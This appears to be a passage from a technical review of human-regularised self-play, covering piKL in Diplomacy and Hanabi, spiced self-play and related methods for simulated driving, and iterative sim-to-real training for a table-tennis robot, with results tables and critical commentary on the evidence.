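The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so the best policy is π\*:

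π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 70% of the time and the second 30%, but the second is worth one point more. Then τ = (0.7, 0.3) and Q = (0, 1). The first action always has a weight of 0.7, and the second action's weight depends on λ.

| λ | Weight of the second action | Probability of the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 · e^0.2 = 0.37 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.3 · e^1 = 0.82 | 54% |
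| 0.2 | 0.3 · e^5 = 44.5 | 98% |

At λ = 5 the agent plays almost as people do, and at λ = 0.2 it nearly always takes the better action. Since λ is measured in points of score, a suitable value depends on the game. The two actions above become equally likely when the rarer one is worth λ·ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85λ, more than the other. An action that people choose once in a thousand times must be worth 6.9λ more than the usual one to become as likely. If the clone gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes it, however much it is worth.

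When two actions are worth the same, the exponential factors cancel and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do. The anchor therefore leads the agent to follow human conventions, such as who attacks and who supports, but the agent can still depart from human habits that lose points.

In Diplomacy, the value of an action depends on what the other six players order at the same moment, so Q is not known in advance. Jacob and colleagues find it by repetition:

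1. The clone proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. Every player picks one of their actions at random, using the piKL probabilities. A second network, trained to predict final scores, estimates the outcome of the combined orders.
3. Each player's Q values become averages over the rounds so far, and the probabilities change accordingly.
4. After many rounds, the agent draws its real move from its average policy.

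The results showed that a human-anchored search can predict people better than a clone alone. In chess, a clone of players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves by itself and 54.3% with the search added. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan ahead, which a network that imitates single moves captures poorly. In Diplomacy, the search with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search with no anchor and predicted people better than that search did. They tested the method on recorded games and against other programs, without live opponents.

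### Varying λ across players

Predicting what people will do calls for a large λ, while choosing a strong reply calls for a small one, so a single value cannot suit both tasks. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separates the two with DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL"). In each round of the search, every player draws a new λ from the values 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The search therefore covers a mixture of players, some who stick to human habits and some who mostly pursue the score. The agent then chooses its real move with λ = 0.0001.

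Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so these λ values are less extreme than they look. In the 70–30 choice above, a player with λ = 0.1 is equally likely to choose either action when the rarer one is worth 8.5 percentage points more. At λ = 0.0001, the difference needed is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. On the first turn, all the λ values are higher, and the agent itself uses 0.01, which keeps its openings varied and close to human ones.

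The agent also uses DiL-piKL during training. It starts from the networks trained on human games and plays against copies of itself, running the search on every turn. One network learns to predict the resulting scores, and another learns to propose the moves that players with various values of λ would make. The anchor stays fixed, so the penalty for departing from human play is always relative to the original recorded games, however long training lasts.

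Both uses mattered. When Bakhtin and colleagues added the new search to networks trained only on human games, the agent did hardly any better than with an ordinary search. With networks trained under DiL-piKL, it did much better. Part of the reason is that the value of a position depends on how well everyone plays afterwards. A network trained only on games continued by clones values positions as if blunders will follow, so it misjudges positions that competent players could hold. Bakhtin and colleagues also confirmed that, without an anchor, an agent that starts from human play drifts away from it. An agent that began with the human-trained networks and then trained by ordinary self-play became steadily worse at predicting people's moves.

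### The Diplomacy tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. They earned an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to collude.

The agents Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High trained with DiL-piKL, Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1 and High with 0.01 and 0.1. BRBot was a best response to the human clone, and DORA again trained by self-play alone. The ranks below cover the four agents and the 39 people who played at least five games. They are based on Elo ratings that adjust for the strength of the opponents and the country each player started with.

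| Agent | Games | Average score (± standard error) | Rank out of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The two Diplodocus agents had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. Their lead over DORA is several times what chance would usually produce, but their lead over BRBot is smaller than its standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament alone does not show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. They have stronger evidence for its advantage over BRBot from games among programs, where the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%.

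Three expert players also reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, though they disagreed about which of the two. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". They complained that DORA picked fights with too many neighbours at once and misjudged what people would do, which fits the earlier results. BRBot sent offers of support to everyone, which one expert considered no better than sending none. Even Diplodocus-High had trouble adapting, and often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it. An anchor keeps the agent close to what people generally do, which may not suit a particular player.

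All of this work used a lot of human data. The anchor learned from about 46,000 games on the website webdiplomacy.net, using only the moves of the better half of the players. The Diplomacy work shows how an anchor functions, but not how few recordings it needs. Cornelisse and colleagues later measured that in driving.

### Human-regularised agents for Hanabi

Unlike Diplomacy, where the agent also has rivals to beat, Hanabi is a purely cooperative card game for two to five players. Nearly all of its difficulty lies in conventions. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. The team tries to build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or one number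 in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. A third wrong play ends the game with a score of zero.

Hanabi allows too few hints to describe every card, so good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. A group might agree, for example, that pointing out a single card means "play this now". A partner who takes that hint literally wastes it, and one who assumes this meaning when it wasn't intended may lose a life. Agents playing with copies of themselves don't have this problem. The agent in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) averages 24.65 points with two players and gets a perfect score in 78% of games.

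In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an agent to play with people, starting from about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. The people in these games averaged 15.9 points. A clone trained on the games predicted 64% of human moves and averaged 19.7 points when paired with a copy of itself, partly because it always took its most probable action and so avoided many of the occasional mistakes people make.

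An ordinary best response to this clone averaged 23.2 points with it. Hu and colleagues found that suspiciously high for a team with such a modest player in it, and thought the agent was probably exploiting the clone's quirks. Their own method, piKL3, uses the anchor in three steps:

1. *Build better human models.* Simulated players search for good moves with the piKL formula, anchored to the clone, with values of λ centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. A new network imitates 250,000 of their games and takes λ as an input, so it can play at several levels of skill. With a copy of itself it averages from 21.8 points at λ = 10 to 22.7 at λ = 1.
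2. *Train a best response that stays near human play.* The agent learns with the new network as its partner, but picks the action with the highest Q(a) + λ·ln τ(a), with λ = 0.1. If people choose one action half the time and another 1% of the time, the agent takes the rare one only if it expects at least 0.1·ln 50, or 0.39 points, more from it.
3. *Search during the game.* Before each move, the agent guesses its own hand many times over and simulates how the game might continue. The anchor is now the best response from the second step, with λ = 2, so the search overrules it mainly when a move looks disastrous. This protects against blunders in situations that never arose in training.

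The first step alone kept 500 graphics processors busy for 42 hours.

### Hanabi games with people

In the first test, 56 people of varied skill each played one game with piKL3, one with the ordinary best response, and one with a human expert they had not met. The order was random, and nobody knew who their partner was. Teams averaged 17.2 points with piKL3, 16.7 with the ordinary best response, and 14.5 with a human expert. The ordinary best response scored more than six points lower with real people than with its clone.

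Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the experts, but the evidence is rather thin. piKL3's 2.6-point lead is about 1.4 times its standard error if the games are treated as independent. The lead also depends on the partner. Beginners did much better with either agent than with an expert, whereas experts averaged 23.1 with another expert and 19.3 with piKL3. Experts mostly share a few well-known sets of conventions and tend to play on other websites, so the training games contained little of their style.

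The second test paired the two agents with expert partners over repeated games. Teams with piKL3 averaged 22.2 points over 113 games, 32% of them perfect. Teams with the ordinary best response averaged 21.2 points over 111 games, 23% of them perfect. Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games, which match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double both. The anchor probably helps, but two experiments with people did not establish that it does, and the researchers lacked the resources to test the three steps separately. They say the method's main limitation is that it needs a large set of human games.

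### A challenge with 3,079 human games

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set out to measure what researchers can do with less human data. They collected 147,621 games from another website, hanab.live, but released only 3,079 of them, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The two-player games contain about 120,000 moves. Entrants can train on the released games and use any amount of simulation. They then get a single run of 1,000 games with human proxies. The organisers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train against them.

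The proxies are themselves a product of anchored self-play. Dizdarević and colleagues first trained clones on nearly the whole archive. The three-player clones were so fragile that they lost all their lives in 71% of games with their own copies. The researchers then continued training by self-play, minimising

(1 − λ)·L + λ·D(τ‖π)

where L is the usual self-play loss and λ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in piKL, so it punishes the agent most for giving up something people do. Jacob and colleagues had found that the exact form mattered little in their own work.

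After this training, the three-player proxies lost all their lives in 0.3% of games. The proxies became somewhat worse at predicting human moves, by 3 to 8 percentage points in the two-player game. When the researchers set λ to zero and changed nothing else, the agents soon lost the ability to play, regained it slowly, and coordinated badly with both the clones and the proxies.

The table gives average scores with the proxies. Methods marked "released" trained on the 3,079 games, and those marked "full" used the whole archive, which entrants cannot use.

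| Method | Human games | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.0 | – |
| Best response to a clone | released | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Self-play anchored to a clone | released | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | none | 9.9 | 14.6 |
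| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Clone | released | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Best response to a clone | full | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Proxies with each other | full | 22.8 | 20.9 |

Off-belief learning, which used no human games, got the best two-player score. It begins with agents that take hints literally, because they interpret every earlier move as if the partner had chosen it at random. Each later level learns to interpret moves as those of the level below. The resulting meanings grow out of the literal content of the hints and evidently overlap with the ones people use. Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of off-belief learning to test. Other-Play, which stops agents from building conventions on arbitrary differences such as those between colours, scored much lower.

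The released games did help some methods. A best response to a clone scored 19.4 with two players, nearly twice as much as ordinary self-play with the same type of network. With three players it scored 11.9, compared with 6.3 for self-play. Anchored self-play beat the clone it started from by more than 10 points in both versions of the game. It also beat ordinary self-play by 2.6 points with two players and 7.7 with three, though some of that gain may come from its different type of network. The two-player clone by itself predicted human moves better than any other entry but lost most of its games.

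The anchor's quality seems to limit anchored self-play here. With a clone trained on the full archive, the same general procedure produced the proxies, which score 22.8 with each other. With a clone trained on 1,858 games, it produced an agent that scores 12.8 with the proxies. The difference is partly because the proxies learned from the same recordings and so suit each other. But penalizing an agent for departing from the clone's play also preserves the clone's mistakes, and a clone trained on few Hanabi games makes many. A best response uses the clone only as a partner and does not have to imitate it, which may be why it performed better with the same two-player games.

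Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot make effective use of small human datasets. Their two-player results support a narrower claim, that none of the methods they tried with human games matched the best method that didn't use human games. They did not try adding the human games to off-belief learning.

Agents can also get human conventions from written descriptions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explains that players on hanab.live follow the H-Group conventions, which their community publishes and teaches. Adding a description of these conventions to the instructions of the language model DeepSeek-R1 raised its two-player score from 5.4 to 9.9, though it played only 100 games per setting. Newer models still trail off-belief learning. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports two-player tests with a bot from the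 challenge, in which off-belief learning averaged 19.7 points, while policies produced by coding agents averaged 13.7 with GPT-5.5 and 11.1 with Claude Sonnet 5. In the same tests, agents trained with a form of self-play averaged 24.4 with partners from separate training runs but only 11.6 with the bot, so a convention that independent agents reliably discover can still be wrong for playing with people.

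No people took part in the challenge's tests, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between people and the proxies to future work. The proxies also represent unusually skilled players. Two-player games in the archive average 23.1 points, compared with 15.9 on BoardGameArena, and none ended with a score of zero, so the archive apparently omits lost games. An agent that does well in the challenge has learned to play with experienced players who follow one system, and may do worse with beginners, who made up almost a third of the testers in the study by Hu and colleagues.

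## Driving: thirty minutes of human data and sixty years of self-play

The anchors for Diplomacy and Hanabi mostly came from tens of thousands of human games or more. Cornelisse and colleagues tested how short a recording of human driving can be and still help. They trained the same agent with anchors fitted to 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours, or 30 hours of driving. They call the method *spiced self-play* because a little human data, like a pinch of spice, changed the result.

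### How spiced self-play works

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of 500,000 nine-second traffic scenes published by the robotaxi company Waymo. Each scene has a map of the road and the positions of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians every tenth of a second. Training has two stages:

1. *Fit the anchor.* Cornelisse and colleagues took 67, 200, 1,200 or 12,000 scenes and kept only the path of the car that made the recording, which an expert was driving by hand. The logs contain positions but no actions, so the researchers worked out which movement would have carried the car from each position to the next. They trained a clone to predict these movements and then froze it.
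2. *Train by self-play.* A new policy starts from scratch and controls every road user in a scene, up to 32 of them. Each road user observes its own speed and destination, the nearest others within 50 metres, and the nearby road. It earns +1 for getting within two metres of its destination, −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The 20 billion steps took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

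The second stage minimises

L = L_RL + λ · E[ D(τ‖π) ]

L_RL is the loss of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which falls as rewarded actions become more likely. D(τ‖π) is the KL divergence between the anchor τ and the policy π, and E averages it over the situations the policy reaches during training. As in piKL, λ controls how strongly the loss penalises departures from human behaviour, and here it is fixed at 0.075. The penalty applies even in situations missing from the recordings, though the anchor's predictions may be poor there.

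### What the penalty punishes

The penalty in piKL was D(π‖τ), with the policy first. Spiced self-play puts the anchor first, as the training of the Hanabi proxies did, and this changes what the agent pays for. Suppose that behind a slow car the anchor brakes with probability 0.599, changes lane with probability 0.4, and drives onto the verge with probability 0.001. Two agents depart from it in different ways:

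| Agent | Brake | Change lane | Verge | D(anchor‖policy) | D(policy‖anchor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always brakes | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Takes the verge half the time | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

D(anchor‖policy) weights each action by how often people take it. The first agent changes lane only 1% of the time, while people do so 40% of the time, and that alone adds 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.01), or 1.48, to its penalty. The second agent often drives on the verge, but people almost never do, so the verge has a weight of only 0.001 in the sum. Most of the second agent's penalty comes from halving the probability of the two human choices. D(policy‖anchor) weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so it ranks the two agents in the opposite order.

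Spiced self-play therefore discourages the agent from dropping human habits and relies on the reward to deter most of what people avoid, such as leaving the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same direction because it preserves likely human actions while letting the agent adapt where it has to.

Putting the anchor first in the penalty also suits a short recording, which will lack most emergencies. Suppose an agent swerves with probability 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among other actions in human proportions. Its penalty is about ln 100, or 4.6, whether the anchor gave the swerve one chance in a thousand or one in a million. With the policy first, the penalty would be 6.8 in the first case and 13.6 in the second.

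### Results among recorded drivers

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agents in 10,000 scenes held out of training. In each scene, the agent drove one car and all other road users repeated their recorded movements. Recorded cars cannot brake for the agent and sometimes run into it from behind, so the researchers also counted *at-fault* collisions, in which the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. They compared their agents with SMART, a leading imitation model.

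| Training | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
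| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of driving cut at-fault collisions to a third of plain self-play's rate, and the difference is well outside the published margins of error. More data did not clearly lower the rate further. SMART had more than twice as many at-fault collisions after training on the whole dataset. The figure of 52 days counts only the recording cars. The model also learned from the other vehicles in the scenes, which brings the total to roughly 260 days by the researchers' estimate of five vehicles per scene. (SMART's low rate of reaching the goal is a less fair comparison, because it apparently receives no destination.)

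However, the 30-minute anchor hardly changed how often the agent reached its goal safely, because the agent hit other road users less often but left the road more often. The recordings may partly explain why it left the road more. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' movements in the simulator, rounding them to its fixed set of actions, the cars crossed a road edge in 1.2% of scenes.

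The agent trained with only 10 minutes of human driving data had more collisions in total than plain self-play, but most were not its fault by the researchers' definition. Subtracting the at-fault collision rate from the total rate gives 2.5% for this agent and 0.6% for plain self-play. Perhaps an agent with a rough anchor slows down or hesitates where the recorded driver did not, and the recorded car behind drives into it. A real driver in the car behind might have braked in time, but might also have hit it.

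### Severity, pace and realism

The anchor also made the remaining collisions less violent. The average change in a car's velocity at impact, the usual measure of severity, fell only slightly, from 2.1 to 1.8 metres per second, but the worst case fell from 14.8 to 7.4. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, in 23% of plain self-play's at-fault collisions and in 2% of the spiced agent's, which is probably a single collision.

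Plain self-play agents drive too fast. They finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, while the spiced agents took 6.4 seconds and the recorded drivers up to nine. They hurry because of discounting, a standard part of reinforcement learning that makes later rewards count for less. Here the discount is 1% per step, so reaching the goal is worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. Nothing in the reward favours a normal pace, so that has to come from the anchor. The anchor reduced the average distance between the agent and the recorded driver from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the route, and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. In the researchers' videos, the spiced agents also leave larger gaps and yield more at junctions.

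A standard realism score compares simulated traffic with recordings on features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other road users. Plain self-play scored 0.680. Anchoring it to 30 minutes of human data raised the score to 0.725, but more human data did not raise it further. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of their clones limits the score. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, despite its collisions.

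That last result is less surprising given that the score measures resemblance to one set of recordings. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and their agent drove straight on. The agent got a low score for its use of the map even though it stayed on the road. When sensor errors make a recorded car appear to crash, an agent can even raise its score by repeating the crash.

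### Human data outside the thirty minutes

The thirty minutes include only the driving used to fit the anchor. Self-play also needs starting scenes, and Cornelisse and colleagues took up to 50,000 of them from the Waymo logs. Each scene supplied a map, the road users' starting positions, and their goals, which were their last recorded positions. At nine seconds each, 50,000 scenes amount to 125 hours of recorded traffic.

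The researchers call this *metadata* and consider it much easier to collect than demonstrations, since self-play does not use the movements in between. The amount still matters a great deal. With the 30-minute anchor, the agent had at-fault collisions in 14% of tests when it trained on only 10 scenes, compared with 0.7% when it trained on 50,000. Starting positions and goals probably convey some driving conventions too. A car that starts in the right-hand lane, with a goal further along the same lane, has little reason to cross to the left. This may be why plain self-play did so well with a reward that doesn't depend on lanes.

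(An appendix to the study puts plain self-play's at-fault rate with 50,000 scenes at 0.5 to 1%, which would remove most of the anchor's advantage. The main results give 2.1%, and the researchers' count of 213 at-fault collisions in 10,000 scenes supports the higher figure.)

Many Waymo scenes involve little interaction, so Cornelisse and colleagues also picked the 200 in which the test car's path crossed other paths most often. They ran each scene ten times with recorded traffic and ten times with cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The table gives at-fault collision rates for agents trained on 50,000 scenes, with SMART for comparison.

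| Training | Human driving | Recorded traffic | Rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART | 52 days | 2.7% | – |

Every anchor helped among recorded drivers, but the spiced agents' at-fault collision rates were two to five times as high as in ordinary scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their agents keep the same lead over SMART here, but their at-fault collision figures do not support this, because SMART did about as well as the agents with 30 minutes and 3 hours of driving. Among the rule-based cars, which react to the agent, unlike the recorded drivers, the anchor reduced the rate by only one percentage point with 30 minutes of data and almost nothing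 with 3 hours. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

The variety of training scenes mattered at least as much as the anchor. An agent trained with the 30-minute anchor on only 1,000 scenes had at-fault collisions in 5.9% of the tests with recorded traffic. Plain self-play without human demonstrations did slightly better when trained on 50,000 scenes.

No person drove alongside any of these agents. Recorded traffic is a human proxy, and as with the proxies in Overcooked, an agent can score well against it by training on the same kind of partner. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents against recorded traffic, the at-fault rate in that traffic fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%, lower than any spiced agent achieved. The same agents collided more often, at 0.8% to 1.2%, when they drove among copies of themselves. Agents trained by self-play probably did better among copies of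 themselves because they had trained with partners that react and improve.

Self-play does not always help, though. *DriveZero* (2026) compares an agent that trained in a mixture of recorded and rule-based traffic with versions that also trained alongside copies of themselves. The self-play versions had twice as many training updates, but their average results on six tests were about the same.

### Writing the conventions into the reward

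Engineers can also try to specify good driving directly. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained an agent with no human driving data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, generated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At their stated price of less than $5 per million kilometres, that costs under $8,000.

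The reward had nine terms, covering reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position and direction, forward progress, reversing, red lights, and a small penalty for each time step. Each simulated driver got random weights for many of the terms and received them as an input, so a single network learned many driving styles. Some drivers were cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Drivers could not see one another's weights, so they had to cope with all of these styles.

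Other choices compensated for known weaknesses of self-play. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments, so that the rest would not rely on perfect cooperation. The designers also limited red lights to ten seconds, because discounting reduces the value of a delayed goal so much that running a long light can earn more reward than waiting. In later tests, the agents still waited at much longer lights.

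One trained policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes built from Waymo recordings, and the researchers judged five of them avoidable and its own fault. The other cars in those scenes followed recorded routes at speeds set by a rule, so the result is not comparable with the at-fault rates of spiced self-play. With all drivers set to prioritise safety, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but the traffic was made up of copies of itself, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would drive among people. The policy's realism score was 0.62.

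GIGAFLOW shows that driving among replayed or rule-based traffic does not require demonstrations. But its reward contains much human knowledge, including which direction to drive in each lane and when to stop. Those rules are easy to write down, but it is harder to specify how large a gap another driver finds comfortable or when to give way at a crowded junction. Recordings of human driving include examples of both, so nobody has to define them.

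A later attempt shows how hard it is to design a reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes agents trained by similar methods for the streets of Tartu, in Estonia. They fell short of GIGAFLOW's results. They exploited flaws in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. The agents were also trained with less computation, so the reward was not the only difference.

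Researchers who avoid human data reasonably object to anchors. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that an imitation penalty keeps an agent close to the recorded demonstrations and prevents it from exploring freely. In spiced self-play this constraint is evidently weak, because the agent reached its goal safely in 97% of scenes, while its anchor, built from 30 minutes of human data, did so in only 37%. The anchor could still be contributing to the higher off-road rate.

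### Earlier and larger anchors

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) had already used thirty minutes of human data in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They fitted an anchor to 200 Waymo scenes and used the same direction of penalty. Their simulator ran at only about 2,000 steps per second, so they trained for 140 million steps on those scenes, which took five days. In unseen scenes with recorded traffic, the anchored agent collided in 14.7% of tests, compared with 27.3% for plain self-play. The anchored agent left the road more often here too, in 9.3% of tests compared with 7.0%.

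By 2026 the collision rates were 2.0% and 2.7%. The tests differed in some details, but the amount of human driving was the same, so nearly all the improvement must have come from other changes. The newer agents had over 140 times as much simulated experience and up to 250 times as many scenes. Plain self-play improved more than the anchored agent, shrinking the gap between them from nearly 13 percentage points to less than one.

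Chang and colleagues took the opposite approach to human data in SPACeR, using a version of SMART trained on the full Waymo dataset as the anchor. The anchor's input covers the whole scene, while each self-play agent observes only its surroundings. They put the policy first in the KL penalty, as in piKL, and added a reward for actions to which the anchor assigns high probability. The penalty improved realism, but the extra reward alone did not. After a billion steps, SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play.

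That gain of 0.031 is smaller than the 0.045 that Cornelisse and colleagues got from 30 minutes of driving, though the two teams' set-ups and starting scores differed. In SPACeR's main experiments, for instance, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training. When Chang and colleagues tried the 2024 method with a simple clone trained on the dataset's training scenes, realism rose by only 0.006. Cornelisse and colleagues got a larger gain from a similar method and far less human data, but they trained for 20 times as long. Neither study tested whether the longer training explains the difference.

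The anchor did not have to be very good. When Chang and colleagues used a much smaller model that scored 0.636 by itself, the agent still reached 0.732. They conclude that the anchor works as a loose guide and that self-play corrects many of its faults. The small model had still learned from the full dataset, so this result does not show that a short recording would be enough.

### Reusing human data in another city

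An anchor from one city may also help in another city with no recorded driving. Wang and colleagues tested this by moving an agent from Boston, where people drive on the right, to Singapore, where they drive on the left. They fitted a clone to 3,200 Boston scenes, or about eight hours of driving if each scene counts once. They then trained it further by self-play on maps of Singapore, with the original Boston clone as the anchor.

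The NOMAD method uses a simple program to place cars on the lanes and choose their destinations, instead of taking starting positions and goals from logs. The program uses only the map, speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density. This makes it seem less likely that spiced self-play needs human recordings for its metadata, at least where good maps exist.

| Training | Reached goal in Singapore | Realism |
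|---|---|---|
| Clone of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Clone of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

The ranges cover versions saved during training, and the versions that reached the goal more often were slightly less realistic. Most of the improvement came from handling the roads better, with failures that involved leaving the road falling from 36% to under 1%. Self-play in Boston helped much less, so the agent needed practice on the local map. An agent trained by self-play in Singapore without an anchor reached the goal almost every time but scored lower for realism, so Boston habits of acceleration and braking were evidently still useful in Singapore.

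Wang and colleagues also trained an agent with 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes, and it did only modestly better than NOMAD. Local recordings may matter more on real roads. A map shows which side to drive on but not how readily drivers let others in, and the researchers list the lack of such local customs as a limitation. The Singapore recordings served only as a test, and all the driving took place in simulation.

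The agents in spiced self-play, GIGAFLOW, SPACeR and NOMAD receive the positions of nearby road users directly, but a real car has to infer them from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a simulator that trains agents on camera-like images at 50,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. With some further adaptation, the policies can also drive from real-world observations.

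## Table tennis: alternating simulation with short sessions against people

Training a robot in simulation to play table tennis with people requires a model of how people play with that robot. What people hit depends on what the robot returns, so recordings of their play can only be collected with a robot that can already keep a rally going. *i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way around this circular dependency. Its method, Iterative Sim-to-Real, starts with a crude model of a person, uses it to train a mediocre robot, and then uses each to improve the other.

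### The Iterative Sim-to-Real loop

The robot was an industrial arm with a paddle at the end, mounted on a sliding base. Its policy was a network with only 976 weights. The network received the recent positions of the ball and the robot's joints, and set the speed of eight joints 75 times a second. The task was for the robot and a person to keep the ball in play together for as long as possible.

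Training split rallies into single shots, and the robot earned a reward for hitting each incoming ball back over the net. A robot that can return every ball a person is likely to hit can rally indefinitely, so the simulator only has to reproduce the kinds of balls people hit.

The human model was therefore just a set of ranges. For each recorded shot, a program found the starting position and velocity that best reproduced the ball's path. The researchers discarded outliers and kept the lowest and highest values of eight quantities: three coordinates of position, three of velocity, and two for where the ball landed. The simulator drew each new ball at random from within these 16 limits. The loop then ran as follows:

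1. Record a person hitting balls across the table while the robot does nothing, and fit the first ranges.
2. Train a policy in simulation on balls drawn from those ranges.
3. Move the policy to the real robot and continue training for about two hours while the person rallies with it.
4. Add the person's shots from that session to the recordings and refit the ranges.
5. Take the policy back to simulation, train it on the new ranges, and return to step 3.

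Each player went through three rounds, or about six hours with the robot. The training algorithm makes small random changes to the network's weights, tries each change and its opposite, and moves the weights towards the changes that made the most difference to the reward. The published settings imply 30 balls per update on the real robot and 6,000 in simulation. Over the whole procedure, that comes to roughly 6,000 balls from the person and at least 240 million from the simulator.

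### What the extra rounds gained

Five people, four of them from the research team, each trained their own policy. For comparison, each also trained a policy once in simulation, on the first set of ranges, and then fine-tuned it on the robot for the same six hours. The players did not know which policy they were testing.

Rallies with the iterated policies averaged 22 hits, and the longest reached 150. An appendix describes reporting only the longest 50 of 60 rallies, which would inflate the results for every method. The overall average was only about 9% higher than with a single round of simulation, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the effect varied between players. Rallies were about 70% longer for the two beginners and 175% longer for the two intermediate players, while the one advanced player did far better with the single-round policy.

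Abeyruwan and colleagues suspect, but could not confirm, that spin caused the reversal. The advanced player's iterated policy returned the ball fast and with topspin, the player replied faster still, and the simulator did not model spin. Chance variation in training might also explain the reversal, since there was only one full run per player and method.

In a third arrangement, the researchers took the ranges from the last round of simulation, trained a new policy on them from scratch, and gave it only about two hours with the person. For beginners and intermediate players, it did about as well as the policy that had gone through the whole loop, so most of the benefit seems to come from the better human model. Each switch from simulation back to the real robot also made rallies noticeably shorter, a loss of performance called the *sim-to-real gap*.

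Policies trained over repeated rounds also kept about 70% of their performance when they played with people who had not helped train them, compared with about 30% for policies trained in a single round.

In a test with one player and no practice on the real robot, ranges set by hand worked as well as the fitted ones when they overlapped heavily with the person's shots. Very wide ranges, meant to cover almost any shot, made rallies about 40% shorter. Guessing the ranges well would have saved many hours, but it requires knowing roughly how people will play.

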